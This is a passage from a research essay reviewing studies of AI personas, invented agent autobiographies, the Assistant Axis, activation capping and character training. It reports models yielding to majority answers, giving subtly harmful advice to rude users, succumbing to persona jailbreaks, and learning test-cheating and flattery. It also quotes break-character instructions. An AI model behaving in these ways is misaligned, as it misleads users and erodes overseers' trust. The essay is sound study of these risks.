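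The researchers then applied the Jacobian lens when a yielding agent gave its new answer. They measured how much more often the original middle step, here Spain, ranked among the 100 most prominent words than an unrelated one did. The difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B and 22 to 24 for the larger Qwen and Gemma, but only 3 for Llama. When they hid the agent's earlier answer, the difference was between 25 and 43 points in all four models. So the agents could state the majority's answer while still representing a premise that pointed to their own. Ni and Zou call this a represented premise and not a belief, since a model might work out "Spain" from the question automatically.

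If three colleagues vouch for an invoice and Mara's agent pays it, the client's money is gone even if the agent's activations still register the missing delivery. Developers may find another result more useful. Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8% of the time when it could see its own earlier answer and 89% of the time when that answer was hidden. An agent that writes down its verdict on an invoice before it hears from anyone else might therefore be much harder to sway, though these figures come from one small model.

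### The actor objection

An actor can play Hamlet every night for a year without believing that anyone has murdered his father. Similarly, an agent might regard Mara as fictional and still reliably do what she would do. If so, a model can behave consistently without believing its autobiography, and tests of belief depth are the wrong way to measure that consistency.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five generic people from the past, using either a system prompt, up to 32 first-person questions and answers about the character's life, or fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. They wrote a line for the character stating something that people of the time believed but that is now known to be false, such as Darwin saying that an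 ether carries light. Then they replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

The models fine-tuned on answers in character defended such claims only 14% of the time when challenged, though they almost always identified themselves as the character when asked. They often withdrew the claim while continuing to speak as the character. They defended claims that were true both then and now 65% of the time, so they did not give way to every challenge equally. A deeper form of character training raised the 14% figure to 62%.

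That last observation can support either side. It confirms that a model can keep playing a character after giving up one of the character's beliefs, as the objection requires. But if Mara stayed in character while conceding that the invoice was fine, she would have kept only her style. The study can't show whether she would concede this, because it challenged facts about nature and history rather than values. Some of the retractions were also reasonable, since a modest naturalist might well reconsider after hearing that many experts disagree.

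The evidence from activations is less clear. In the system-prompt and fine-tuned versions, probes found little change in what the model represented as true, whereas the prompts in the earlier study by Slocum and colleagues made the ordinary probe classify false claims as true. The prompts may explain the difference, because those in the earlier study argued for one specific claim, while a persona prompt leaves the model to infer what Darwin would have thought. An autobiography falls between the two, because it states the events of Mara's life outright but leaves the model to infer most of her values.

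Slocum and colleagues found a weakness in pretence when they told a model to pretend that a false claim was true. The model did well on ordinary questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. In another test, they trained a model on conversations whose system prompt told it to pretend. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer showed any belief in the claim, so the pretence depended on the instruction. Mara's story can stay in her agent's prompt, where the agent would see it every day, but a supplier or a manager could still write something that leads the agent to stop pretending.

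I think the objection shows that a value need not rest on a belief in the story. Plenty of people have become braver or kinder because of a novel, and they stay that way when reminded that the hero is made up. However, these readers have taken on the value themselves, while an actor only portrays it and may stop when the play ends. To find out whether an agent is more like the reader or the actor, the experimenter has to look at what it does after it admits the story is false.

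### Telling Mara that she was never real

The experimenter could give one agent Mara's story and another the control story, then send each a forged invoice. In half the runs, a user first explains that the agent is a language model and that a developer invented its past. In the other half, the user first sends an unrelated message of about the same length. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* notes that an answer can change just because someone asks again, so each run should use a fresh conversation and an invoice the agent hasn't judged before.

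The measure is again the difference between the two agents' reporting rates. These invented figures show how a challenge might change it:

| Condition | Mara's story | Control story | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Challenged, value survives | 59% | 41% | 18 |
| Challenged, value collapses | 42% | 41% | 1 |
| Challenged, both agents become more honest | 75% | 74% | 1 |

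The experimenter should separately score whether the agent admits that its past is invented, as an honest agent would. If it admits this and still reports at a rate of 59%, it has kept the value without the belief, as the actor objection predicts.

The last row of the table would be the easiest to misread, because Mara's story no longer makes a difference there even though her agent reports more invoices after the challenge. The agent with the control story also reports more, perhaps because being told that they are language models returns both agents to the default assistant character.

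## The default assistant character beneath an assigned role

When a user tells Mara's agent that it is a language model, the agent may go back to behaving like an ordinary assistant. The fictional characters in long conversations also became more like ordinary assistants, although no user had challenged them. Researchers disagree about whether a model has a character of its own to go back to, and some have looked for one in the model's activations.

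### Two accounts of what a model is playing

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a dialogue agent has no default character beneath its assigned role and is "role-play all the way down". On this view, the agent continues a text that opens with a description of somebody, and it plays whoever the text so far suggests.

"Role play with large language models" compares the way a model takes on a character to a game of twenty questions. A model told to think of an object doesn't settle on one. It only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier answers. If the player gives up and regenerates the final reply several times, the model may name a different object each time. Similarly, the text so far fits many possible characters, and each new line rules some of them out.

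On this account, Mara's autobiography is the opening of a script. It rules out far more characters than a two-sentence description would, but it leaves open anything it doesn't cover. If the story never shows how Mara treats a friend who has cheated, her agent could report the friend in one run and protect him in the next. Shanahan and colleagues also expect the conversation to extend or overwrite the opening description. A month of invoices would become part of the script, and Mara could turn into almost anyone, depending on the messages. But their paper focuses on base models and gives less attention to the training that makes a chat model friendly and polite.

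That training is central to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. In their account, pre-training teaches a model many personas, and post-training then supplies evidence about which of them the Assistant is. Each helpful reply in the training data makes helpful characters more probable and rude ones less so. Post-training still leaves a range of possible Assistants, which the text in the context window narrows further.

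The reasoning follows Bayes' rule, which for Mara can be written as

odds of Mara after the text = odds of Mara before × (probability of the text if Mara is speaking ÷ probability of the text if the Assistant is speaking)

Suppose, with invented figures, that training has made the Assistant 1,000 times as probable a speaker as Mara, and that her life story is 100,000 times as probable if she is the speaker than if the Assistant is. The odds are then 100 to 1 that the speaker is Mara. Suppose also that each request for a summary or a spreadsheet formula is twice as probable in a chat with an AI assistant as in a conversation with an auditor. After seven such requests, the odds of Mara to the Assistant are 100 to 128, so the Assistant is again the more probable speaker.

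So the persona selection model predicts that an invented life story can override the default assistant character, but that the default is favored at the start and that an agent losing its assigned character will usually move towards the default. The role-play account gives no reason to expect the agent to move towards any one character more than another.

Marks and colleagues have some evidence that the Assistant's preferences affect text in other voices. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a question about dice (heads) and a script for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants, the base model usually gave both outcomes about the same probability. If the Assistant's preferences can influence the coin flip result that the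 model writes for a user, they can probably influence Mara's decisions too.

A reader of the post by Marks and colleagues objected that their account could also have explained the opposite results. Models trained to write insecure code become malicious in other ways, supposedly because malicious people write such code. If the models had stayed well-behaved, the explanation could have been that most insecure code comes from well-meaning amateurs. A co-author replied that the training examples looked deliberately bad, and cited a clearer case, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names started answering as if it were the 19th century. The reader agreed that this was harder to explain away. *Story Imprinting*, a study of fine-tuning on fiction, poses a separate challenge to persona selection.

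The objection applies to Mara too. If her agent stays honest, one can say her story supplied enough evidence, and if it drifts, one can say the default was too probable to overcome. To predict the result, somebody would have to measure the default's strength before running the test.

### Measuring a character inside the model

One way to measure a character is with a persona vector, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, defines as the difference in means between two groups of activations. For honesty, a researcher would have a model answer the same questions as an honest character and as a dishonest one, then calculate

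v = average activations in character − average activations out of character

If a model had only two activations, averaging (4, 1) for the honest character and (1, 1) for the dishonest one, v would be (4, 1) − (1, 1) = (3, 0). Only the first number would reflect honesty. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, or stage of processing.

The researcher can then project the activations from any new reply onto v to measure how far they lie in that direction. In steering, the researcher adds v to the activations while the model writes, which should strengthen the trait, or subtracts v, which should weaken it. Marks and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which system prompts, examples in the prompt and training data all moved models along the same persona vectors. In principle, a developer could therefore compare a life story given in a prompt with one learned in training on a single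 scale.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used this method to map 275 characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each character and asked 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per character. A judge model discarded replies that weren't in character and sorted the rest into those that were fully in character and those in which the model showed some of the role's traits but still identified as an AI. The researchers averaged the activations of each group separately, so a role could have two vectors, and also averaged the activations of the ordinary assistant.

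They then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main one ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant lay almost at the consultants' end. On the other main directions it fell well inside the range. The researchers defined the axis itself more simply, using only the vectors for roles played fully in character:

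Assistant Axis = average activations as the default assistant − average activations across the roles

Steering the base versions of Gemma and a closely related Llama along this axis also made the models describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. This supports the idea that post-training selects from characters already present in the base model.

As an auditor, Mara would presumably sit close to the evaluators and reviewers on this axis, so her persona might barely shift the model along it. A model might also take on her job without taking on her identity. Lu and colleagues tested 50 roles near the default, such as lawyer and debugger, and found that the models typically adopted the role while still identifying as AI. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the Assistant, it began to describe itself with an invented past, as an economist born in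 São Paulo or a debugger named Alex Carter with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose.

Qwen invented these biographies itself when it moved away from its default. This may be a problem for developers, because a vivid human past might push a model away from the region where its honesty training has the most effect.

In another experiment, the researchers had the models answer one harmless question in each of the 275 roles, then asked for something harmful, such as advice on a ransomware attack. The further a model was from the Assistant in its first reply, the more often it gave harmful help in its second, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value. But a model's position on the axis only shows how far it is from the Assistant, not which character it has become. Angels and demons were about equally far away, yet the demons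 gave more harmful answers.

### The default character drifts too

Lu and colleagues studied how a model's character shifts during a conversation by having other language models play users, each with a short backstory and a topic. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four subject areas. The models under test had no system prompt, so any shift was in the default character rather than an assigned one.

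When helping with coding and writing, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved far towards the other end. All three models did this, whichever of three systems played the user. So assigned characters don't have a fixed default to fall back to. If a distressed colleague confided in Mara's agent, the agent could drift away from both Mara and the Assistant.

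"Drift" may be a misleading word for this movement. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message and much less on where the model was before. The content of that message predicted 53–77% of the variance in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. A conversation about grief may therefore take a model further from the default because each message is more emotional than the last, and a request for a checklist could bring it straight back.

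Something like this happened in a single conversation with Qwen. The first message assigned the model the role of an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the model moved far from the Assistant. A question about the broker's background, which required a fictional life story, moved it further away. Requests for ordinary explanations brought it back. After enough of these explanations, it refused to help with a fake passport in half the reruns, though it had answered the earlier unethical requests every time.

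If that pattern is general, it would help explain why HAL 9000 and Lestat faded faster when users asked for recipes than when users interviewed them. It would also be a problem for Mara, because reconciling ledgers is the kind of bounded technical task that keeps a model close to its default. Her character would show more in an interview about her childhood than in her work for the accounts department.

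Coding doesn't always keep the default character stable, though. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from ten organizations in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, mostly in behaviour related to identity and tone. Fifteen turns may be too few for this drift to appear.

### Holding the activations within a range

None of these correlations shows that a model's position on the axis affects what it does. To test that, Lu and colleagues stopped the activations from moving too far from the Assistant, a method they call activation capping. At each chosen layer, they replaced the activations h with

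h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. For example, v could have a length of 1 and τ could be 5. If the model is at 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and moves the model up to 5. If the model is at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona likely to give harmful help. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65–89% of the time, depending on the model. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Because capping changed only the activations, their position on the axis must have at least partly caused the harmful responses.

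The insider-trading broker reveals more about personas. With capping, Qwen would still play the part, but it steered the user towards ethical alternatives or refused outright. Its choices followed the default character, which makes the broker a surface style in the sense used for Mara. The experimenters deliberately produced this split between role and choices, so the result shows that the split can occur within one model, but not how often it occurs in ordinary role-play.

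A developer couldn't use the method unchanged to keep Mara steady, because it would hold the agent near the Assistant and might remove whatever her story added. The developer could instead compute a vector for Mara and set a minimum along it. Lu and colleagues tested only the default character, in open models without reasoning, and recommend repeating the work on more advanced systems.

### What a role keeps of the Assistant

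A vector describes a whole character as one direction, whereas *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) breaks activations into thousands of smaller components called features, many of which have a recognisable effect on the text. It compares Gemma-3-4B as the default assistant, as one of four assigned characters and as the author of a story. The characters, each set up by one line in the prompt, were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy.

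The four characters shared many features with the Assistant, while characters in the stories shared hardly any. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of replies from every assigned character. Features for the Assistant's habits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of stories, with one exception. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a model assigned a character keeps a core of the Assistant and adds the character's tone and subject matter, along with a state of immersion.

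The study's design partly explains the contrast with stories. The users were expressing strong emotions, so an English teacher had good reason to comfort them, while a story has no user to comfort. The identity features are better evidence of a default assistant character beneath the role. A janitor or a dog would have no reason to think about being a language model made by Google, yet the feature that represents Gemma as one was active in 11–68% of the assigned characters' replies.

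The researchers also found two features that were rarely active in the default assistant but common in role-play and stories. When they suppressed both, the model sounded like an assistant trying to play someone. They replicated their main findings on Llama-3.1-8B, but both models are small, and each reply in the main dataset was only 50 tokens long. A life story of several thousand words might displace more of the Assistant than "You are Poppy" does.

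The difference between role-play and stories might still interest a developer because, if it holds for longer texts, a model that writes Mara's next scene could portray her with less interference from the Assistant than one that answers as Mara. That would fit Kang's argument for treating a life story as the opening of a document. But a model that writes fiction about an auditor isn't doing an auditor's work, such as reconciling accounts.

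### A default shared across contexts

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose a similar arrangement, in which one default persona affects behaviour in every context and each system prompt adds a local persona on top of it.

Their motivating example is a version of Qwen3-4B that they fine-tuned, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests. It then accepted all of them. When a system prompt told it to refuse anything harmful, it still accepted 26.2%, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt. When a prompt told the original model to accept everything, it accepted only 76.1% of harmful requests.

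The prompt did remove almost three-quarters of the acceptances. The model only had to reply "ACCEPT" or "REFUSE", so the figures don't show whether it would have given the help. A simpler explanation, with no persona involved, may be that training made acceptance more probable in every context and the prompt cancelled part of the increase.

The main experiment is harder to explain that way. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned 120 models, covering four behaviours, 15 system prompts and two original models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering users and cheating on coding tests. For each model they calculated

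narrowness = rate of the behaviour under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

One model learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It did so in 56% of replies under that prompt and 39% under others. In another experiment, with three other training prompts, the averages were 64% under the training prompt and 0.4% under others, so the models almost never showed the habit outside the prompt where they had learned it.

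Before any of this training, the researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from those it had with no added prompt, using the same cosine formula that Luo and Laban used for drift. Training under prompts further from the default produced narrower behaviours, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, which correspond to about 52% and 35% of the variance. In the hierarchy's terms, training under a prompt close to the default changes the shared persona, so the behaviour spreads, while training under a distant prompt mostly changes the local one.

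The researchers then reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014 by training a model under a "playful mentor" prompt to answer ordinary web text as it would have with no prompt. When they next taught it to cheat on coding tests under the mentor prompt, the habit was no longer specific to that prompt. The narrowness was −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the first stage.

This is stronger evidence than the correlation, though one control complicates it. Bringing together two personas unrelated to the mentor barely changed the distance, yet it lowered flattery's narrowness from 26.0 to 16.9 points and raised cheating's from 18.5 to 26.0. Any extra training can apparently shift these figures by several points. Matching the default still had a much larger effect on flattery, lowering its narrowness to 5.6 points.

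Zhao and colleagues used activation patching to locate the two levels inside the model. They ran a fine-tuned model on a prompt but replaced its activations at one layer with those of the original model. They did this either at the system prompt or at the markers that open the assistant's turn, which are the same in every context. If the learned behaviour became rarer, the replaced activations had been contributing to it.

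Patching the system prompt tended to reduce narrow behaviours more than patching the assistant markers did, while the reverse tended to be true for broad behaviours. In a model that had learned to cheat under the "helpful assistant" prompt, replacing the activations at the assistant markers in one middle layer cut cheating from 72% to 46%. The researchers suggest that the default persona may act through the markers and the local persona through the system prompt. The separation can't be complete, because the markers come after the system prompt and their activations can include information from it.

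Mara's story in a system prompt would belong to the local level, and the default character would still influence the model's behavior. How far the story would move the model from that default is unknown, because all 15 prompts in the main experiment were short.

### From activations to a disposition

None of these measurements can establish by itself that an agent has a disposition, which depends on what it does across many situations. A persona vector comes from the text a model writes in character, and characters differ in vocabulary as well as values. The vector for a bard who speaks in rhyme will be far from a consultant's even if both would treat a forged invoice identically. Some of the movement along the Assistant Axis is therefore probably a change of style.

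Mara's agent and the default assistant are both supposed to be honest, so it's hard to tell from behaviour alone which one an honest act comes from. Internal evidence can help. An experimenter could record the activations of Mara's agent and the control agent as they read the same forged invoices, calculate the average difference, and then subtract it from the activations of Mara's agent while it works. If its reporting rate fell from 60% to the control's 40%, the difference would have carried the effect of her story.

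The experimenter could then subtract the same difference in the phone shop. If the agent also became less willing to admit that a phone had been repaired, one internal change would be supporting honesty in both settings. If the subtraction affected only its honesty about invoices, the agent might have two separate habits that look alike. Counting honest acts in each setting couldn't distinguish these possibilities.

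A negative result would be less informative. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe's truth score for a historical character's false claim helped predict whether the model would defend it. Models defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one above. But they also trained models that became broadly harmful, and on some topics those models expressed harmful views strongly while the probe's scores changed little. So if a developer measured Mara's agent and found no trace of her story, the agent might still report more invoices than the control.

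## Training a life story into the model

When a developer fine-tunes a model on Mara's story, every later session starts with whatever the training changed. The developer also loses some control, because they can no longer delete a paragraph if the agent has learned the wrong thing from the story.

### Stories about other people

*Story Imprinting* tests whether fiction alone can change how an assistant behaves. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 on thousands of stories, averaging 500 to 1,000 words, in which one person talks to another. All the characters are human and the narration is in the third person, so nothing suggests that a story is about the model. In the training data, a user asks for a story and the assistant writes it. The researchers then tested the models in ordinary conversations unrelated to fiction.

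The first experiment uses 6,000 stories in which a knowledgeable helper advises someone on an everyday matter, such as planning a trip. In 5,900 of them, both people stay polite and the advice is good. In the other 100, the person asking for help suddenly insults the helper, who keeps a friendly tone but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

Another model then played users who wanted advice on subjects such as medicine, money and home safety, in twelve situations that the stories hadn't covered. GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations when the user turned rude midway, and in none when the user stayed polite. Without training on the 100 stories, it gave rude users harmful advice less than 1% of the time. In one printed conversation, a fine-tuned model gives sensible advice about a circuit breaker that keeps tripping, then recommends bypassing it after the user insults the model.

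The wording of the insults and the advice varied between situations, which suggests the model had learned a way of reacting that it applied to new subjects, rather than a set of phrases. The result is less clear for Kimi-K2.6, which sometimes gave rude users harmful advice even before training. The researchers read some of these conversations and found the model reversing its own safe advice, apparently because it treated the insult as a rejection of that advice, which is closer to flattery than revenge. Training on the harmful stories still made the model give rude users harmful advice more often.

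Mara's story also has a trigger, because she goes to the regulator when her boss tells her to drop the matter. A model could learn that pattern and report any manager who asks it to leave something alone, even one who is right. The polite stories probably helped GPT-4.1 learn when the helper doesn't turn harmful. A developer could similarly add scenes in which Mara's boss explains an odd payment and she accepts the explanation.

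### A dislike that nobody mentions

In the second experiment's stories, the helpers give good advice on every subject and never say which tasks they enjoy. Only the narration hints at their preferences. For example, one helper's fingers stop mid-keystroke when someone mentions spreadsheet ranges, but the helper then explains correctly how to name a range. The researchers removed any story in which the narration stated the preference outright.

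They fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories of each kind, then asked it to choose between a spreadsheet task and one that involved comforting somebody. They also asked it to choose between logic puzzles and finding films or books to suit a mood, a choice that none of the stories had covered.

| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over comforting | Chose logic over mood-based media |
|---|---|---|
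| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets, dislikes comforting | 66% | 61% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets, likes comforting | 16% | 32% |

Training on any stories moved the first figure by seven points, so the neutral stories are the right comparison. Compared with them, one set of stories shifted the spreadsheet choice up by 23 points and the other shifted it down by 27. The upward shift carried over fully to logic puzzles (25 points), but the downward shift was only 4 points there.

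No character in these stories chooses between two tasks, so the model had no such choice to copy. The result is therefore better evidence for the idea behind invented autobiographies than most of the prompt experiments, in which the description often came close to naming the action. However, the experiment measured only a stated preference between tasks, and neither option had a downside for the model.

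The way Mara's life is narrated may therefore matter as much as the plot. If the story dwells on her dread of the month-end accounts, an agent trained on it might report fraud, as hoped, but also prefer to avoid ledgers, even though its job is to work on them.

### Which characters have the most influence

A story usually contains several people, and a developer wants the model to learn from the right one. To find out which characters influence the model most, the researchers gave pairs of characters different harmless quirks. In one pair, a helpful character starts talking about bees when told "don't do X", while a dismissive character talks about crows. Each type of character appears in 4,000 stories, and the phrase and the quirk occur in half of them. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn.

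After training on both sets, the assistant showed the helpful character's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The gap was smaller, roughly 30% against 20%, when the other character was a polite person who asked for help instead of giving it. The researchers call this the affinity effect, meaning that the assistant takes on more from characters who resemble it. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it switched to the dismissive character's quirk, so the model had evidently learned both quirks and linked each to a kind of person.

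This is hard to explain with the persona selection account, in which training data changes a model by giving evidence about who the Assistant is. A third-person story about two strangers is not obviously evidence about the Assistant, and it is hard to think of an existing type of person who brings up bees when told not to do something. The researchers suggest instead that the trigger puts the model in a similar enough internal state in a chat as in a story for the same reaction to follow. They don't say how to calculate that similarity, so we can't yet use their suggestion to predict which traits will transfer.

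Resemblance can depend on details that an author would think trivial. In another set of stories, the helpers owned mugs, clothes or diplomas from particular universities. The researchers added the university names only after the stories were written, so nothing else differed. GPT-4.1 took on the helpers' quirk 49.6% of the time when they came from places like MIT and Harvard, and 21.7% of the time when they came from less prestigious universities. Moral views followed the same pattern. When the elite characters argued for putting future generations first, the model took that side in 54.8% of its free-form answers, compared with 27.5% when the researchers had assigned universities at random. Each story mentioned the objects five to eight times, much more often than normal fiction would, so a single mention would probably have less effect.

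Mara is knowledgeable and tries to protect people, which should increase her influence on the model. But the boss who tells her to drop the case may be charming, well educated and good at explaining things. If he resembles the assistant more than she does, the model could learn more from him. The effect may also weaken when the stories are mixed with other text. In a base model, it was much weaker once the researchers added text like that used in pre-training.

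### Writing a character in the first person

Companies already fine-tune assistants to shape their character. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of this process in *Open Character Training*. They gave three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) eleven personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice.

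The process begins with a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements. The constitution for the humorous persona includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model reads the constitution and answers a question in character, while the model in training answers the same question without the constitution.

The next step, direct preference optimization, adjusts the weights to make the in-character answer more probable relative to the ordinary one. Leaving out two smaller terms that keep training stable, it minimizes

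loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(c) / π₀(c)) − log(π(r) / π₀(r)) ] )

where c is the in-character answer, r the ordinary one, π a probability under the current weights and π₀ the same probability before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is 0.69. Once c is 100 times as probable as before and r a hundredth as probable, the loss is about 0.34.

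The model then produced its own training text. Maiya and colleagues gave it ten prompts about itself, including one for a "long Wikipedia-style biography", and collected 1,000 answers to each. They added 2,000 conversations in which the model talked to itself in character. In its easy-going persona, Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". They fine-tuned the model on all 12,000 texts.

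Unlike Mara's biography, the printed example describes an AI and lists its principles, without life events such as losing a job or disappointing a parent. Like Mara's, though, these biographies are partly meant to let the model work out details of a character that the original description left open.

### Does the training change more than the voice?

Maiya and colleagues avoided questionnaires because they have predicted behaviour poorly. They offered the model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. A judge model then inferred the choice from the reply. After 25,000 replies, the researchers gave each trait an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, in which a player with a 400-point lead is expected to win ten games in eleven.

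Training on the loving persona raised the average correlation between the three models' trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. A character assigned in a prompt tends to fade into the model's default, so training is useful because it can give different models much the same character. Training also lowered the ratings of opposite traits such as arrogance, although the constitutions focused on the traits the researchers wanted.

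The researchers next tried to make the models break character. They sent the models 500 requests, each with one of eight added instructions, such as to ignore any role-play and answer in a way true to their "real identity". A classifier then predicted which of the eleven personas had written each reply. Personas that existed only in a system prompt broke most easily, often reverting to the ordinary helpful assistant. Steering the activations worked well for Llama and Gemma but poorly for Qwen. The full training worked best on average.

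In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in its ordinary voice, the user said "Tell me more", and the trained model continued. The scores below are F1 scores, which reach 1 when the classifier identifies every reply by a persona and never attributes another persona's reply to it.

| Model | Preference training only | With self-written text as well |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
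| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The self-written text seems to help a model return to its character after a lapse, but the models in the last column also had more training overall. Maiya and colleagues leave it to later work to vary the amount and source of that text, which would show whether its content matters.

A larger problem is that the classifier identifies a persona by its writing style. Maiya and colleagues say their training changes "manner over content", and give the example of a user who asks where to buy steroids. The original Llama and the trained versions all decline, but the trained versions do so in different styles, such as joking about Arnold Schwarzenegger or comparing the body to a river carving stone. A score of 0.95 could therefore mean only that a style is very hard to remove. Mara's agent would do well on this test even if it approved the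 forged contract, as long as it kept making dry remarks about auditors under every attack.

Training on the malicious persona lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 67.4% to 53.9%, which is some evidence that it changed more than the model's style. But many of the training answers were subtly wrong, so Llama may only have copied a habit of giving wrong answers.

Sturgeon and colleagues give stronger evidence. This method is the deeper training that made Llama 3.3 70B defend a historical character's false beliefs 62% of the time, instead of 14%. The model also reasoned from those beliefs in follow-up questions 70% of the time, compared with 35% after ordinary fine-tuning on answers in character. The change inside the model was modest. The false beliefs rose by 0.124, instead of 0.05, on a scale where known falsehoods average 0 and truths average 1. All the fine-tuned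 models still had the character's system prompt during these tests, so the results don't show how much of the effect would remain without it.

Fine-tuning may preserve the facts of a life less accurately than a prompt does. *InterviewSim* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on about 1,375 interview answers from each of 100 people, and compared this with putting 100 examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning raised the personality similarity score from 74.8% to 77.8%, but it also raised the share of answers that contradicted the record from 13.8% to 16.6%. A model trained on Mara's life story might resemble her slightly more closely but make more mistakes about her past, such as which client she reported. Those mistakes would matter much less in an agent doing accounts than in a character in a novel.

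### Facts that add up to somebody

A model may also infer a whole person from a few facts. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that fit Adolf Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless by itself, and none was enough to identify him. The model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly malicious. The experiment with archaic bird names comes from the same paper.

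The experiment shows that training on biographical facts can change behavior that none of the facts describe. Its success probably depended on the model already knowing the rest of Hitler's life. Mara is invented, so ninety facts about her could only point to a type of person, or to a real one who happens to fit. If her story resembles that of a famous whistleblower who later became a recluse or a conspiracy theorist, a model might pick up some of that too. Checking each sentence for harmful content wouldn't reveal the problem, because every sentence in the Hitler data was harmless.

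### How far a trained trait spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that such spread can follow a regular pattern. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers about one subject, such as medicine, that were either unsafe or excessively flattering. They measured how often the same behaviour appeared in answers about other subjects. The training answers demonstrated the behaviour directly and did not include a life story.

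If p_in is the rate in the subject used for training and p_out the rate in another subject, then approximately

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope β determines how fast the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. With invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.6 for β, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to 31% of questions about home repairs. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the home repair rate would rise to 54%.

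For each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main results, a single line fitted to all five models explained about 90% or more of the variance. Predicting a model that the researchers had left out of the fit was harder. The median share of variance explained in these predictions was 94% for flattery but 67% for unsafe advice.

Common ways of restraining training barely changed the slope and reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less. Training only the model's last three layers did reduce the slope for unsafe advice. From medicine to home repairs, for example, the slope was 0.37, compared with 0.63 for training only the first three layers. Flattery spread almost one for one whichever layers the researchers trained.

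A developer who trained an accounts agent to be honest would want that honesty to carry over to the phone shop, but would want Mara's distrust of managers to appear only where it is warranted. These results suggest that one training run may not achieve both. It is also unknown whether honesty would spread as readily as flattery or only partly, like unsafe advice.

### A trained trait with money at stake

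Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested a trained character on payoffs, using two Qwen and two Gemma models. Their constitution includes "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control" and also says by how much, with the formula

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

where u is the value of gaining x dollars. A coin flip for $100 or nothing has an average value of −0.684, the same as a certain $38. The agent should therefore take a sure $40 over the flip, but it should also prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5. This makes it possible to tell a weighed preference from a rigid script, because an agent that always plays safe gets the second choice wrong.

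Dhoot and colleagues trained each model to answer open-ended questions as a copy of it would with the constitution in its prompt. They then tested the models on menus of numbered gambles, which they had left out of the training. The Gemma models nearly matched the prompted copies, while the Qwen models improved much less.

The order changed when the researchers altered the format, for example by replacing probabilities with words like "likely" or having the model act through a software tool. The best Qwen models then chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained on worked examples of such gambles. With Gemma, training on examples did as well or better. The larger Gemma was too cautious on every question where the two options were nearly equal, which looks more like following a script than weighing the options.

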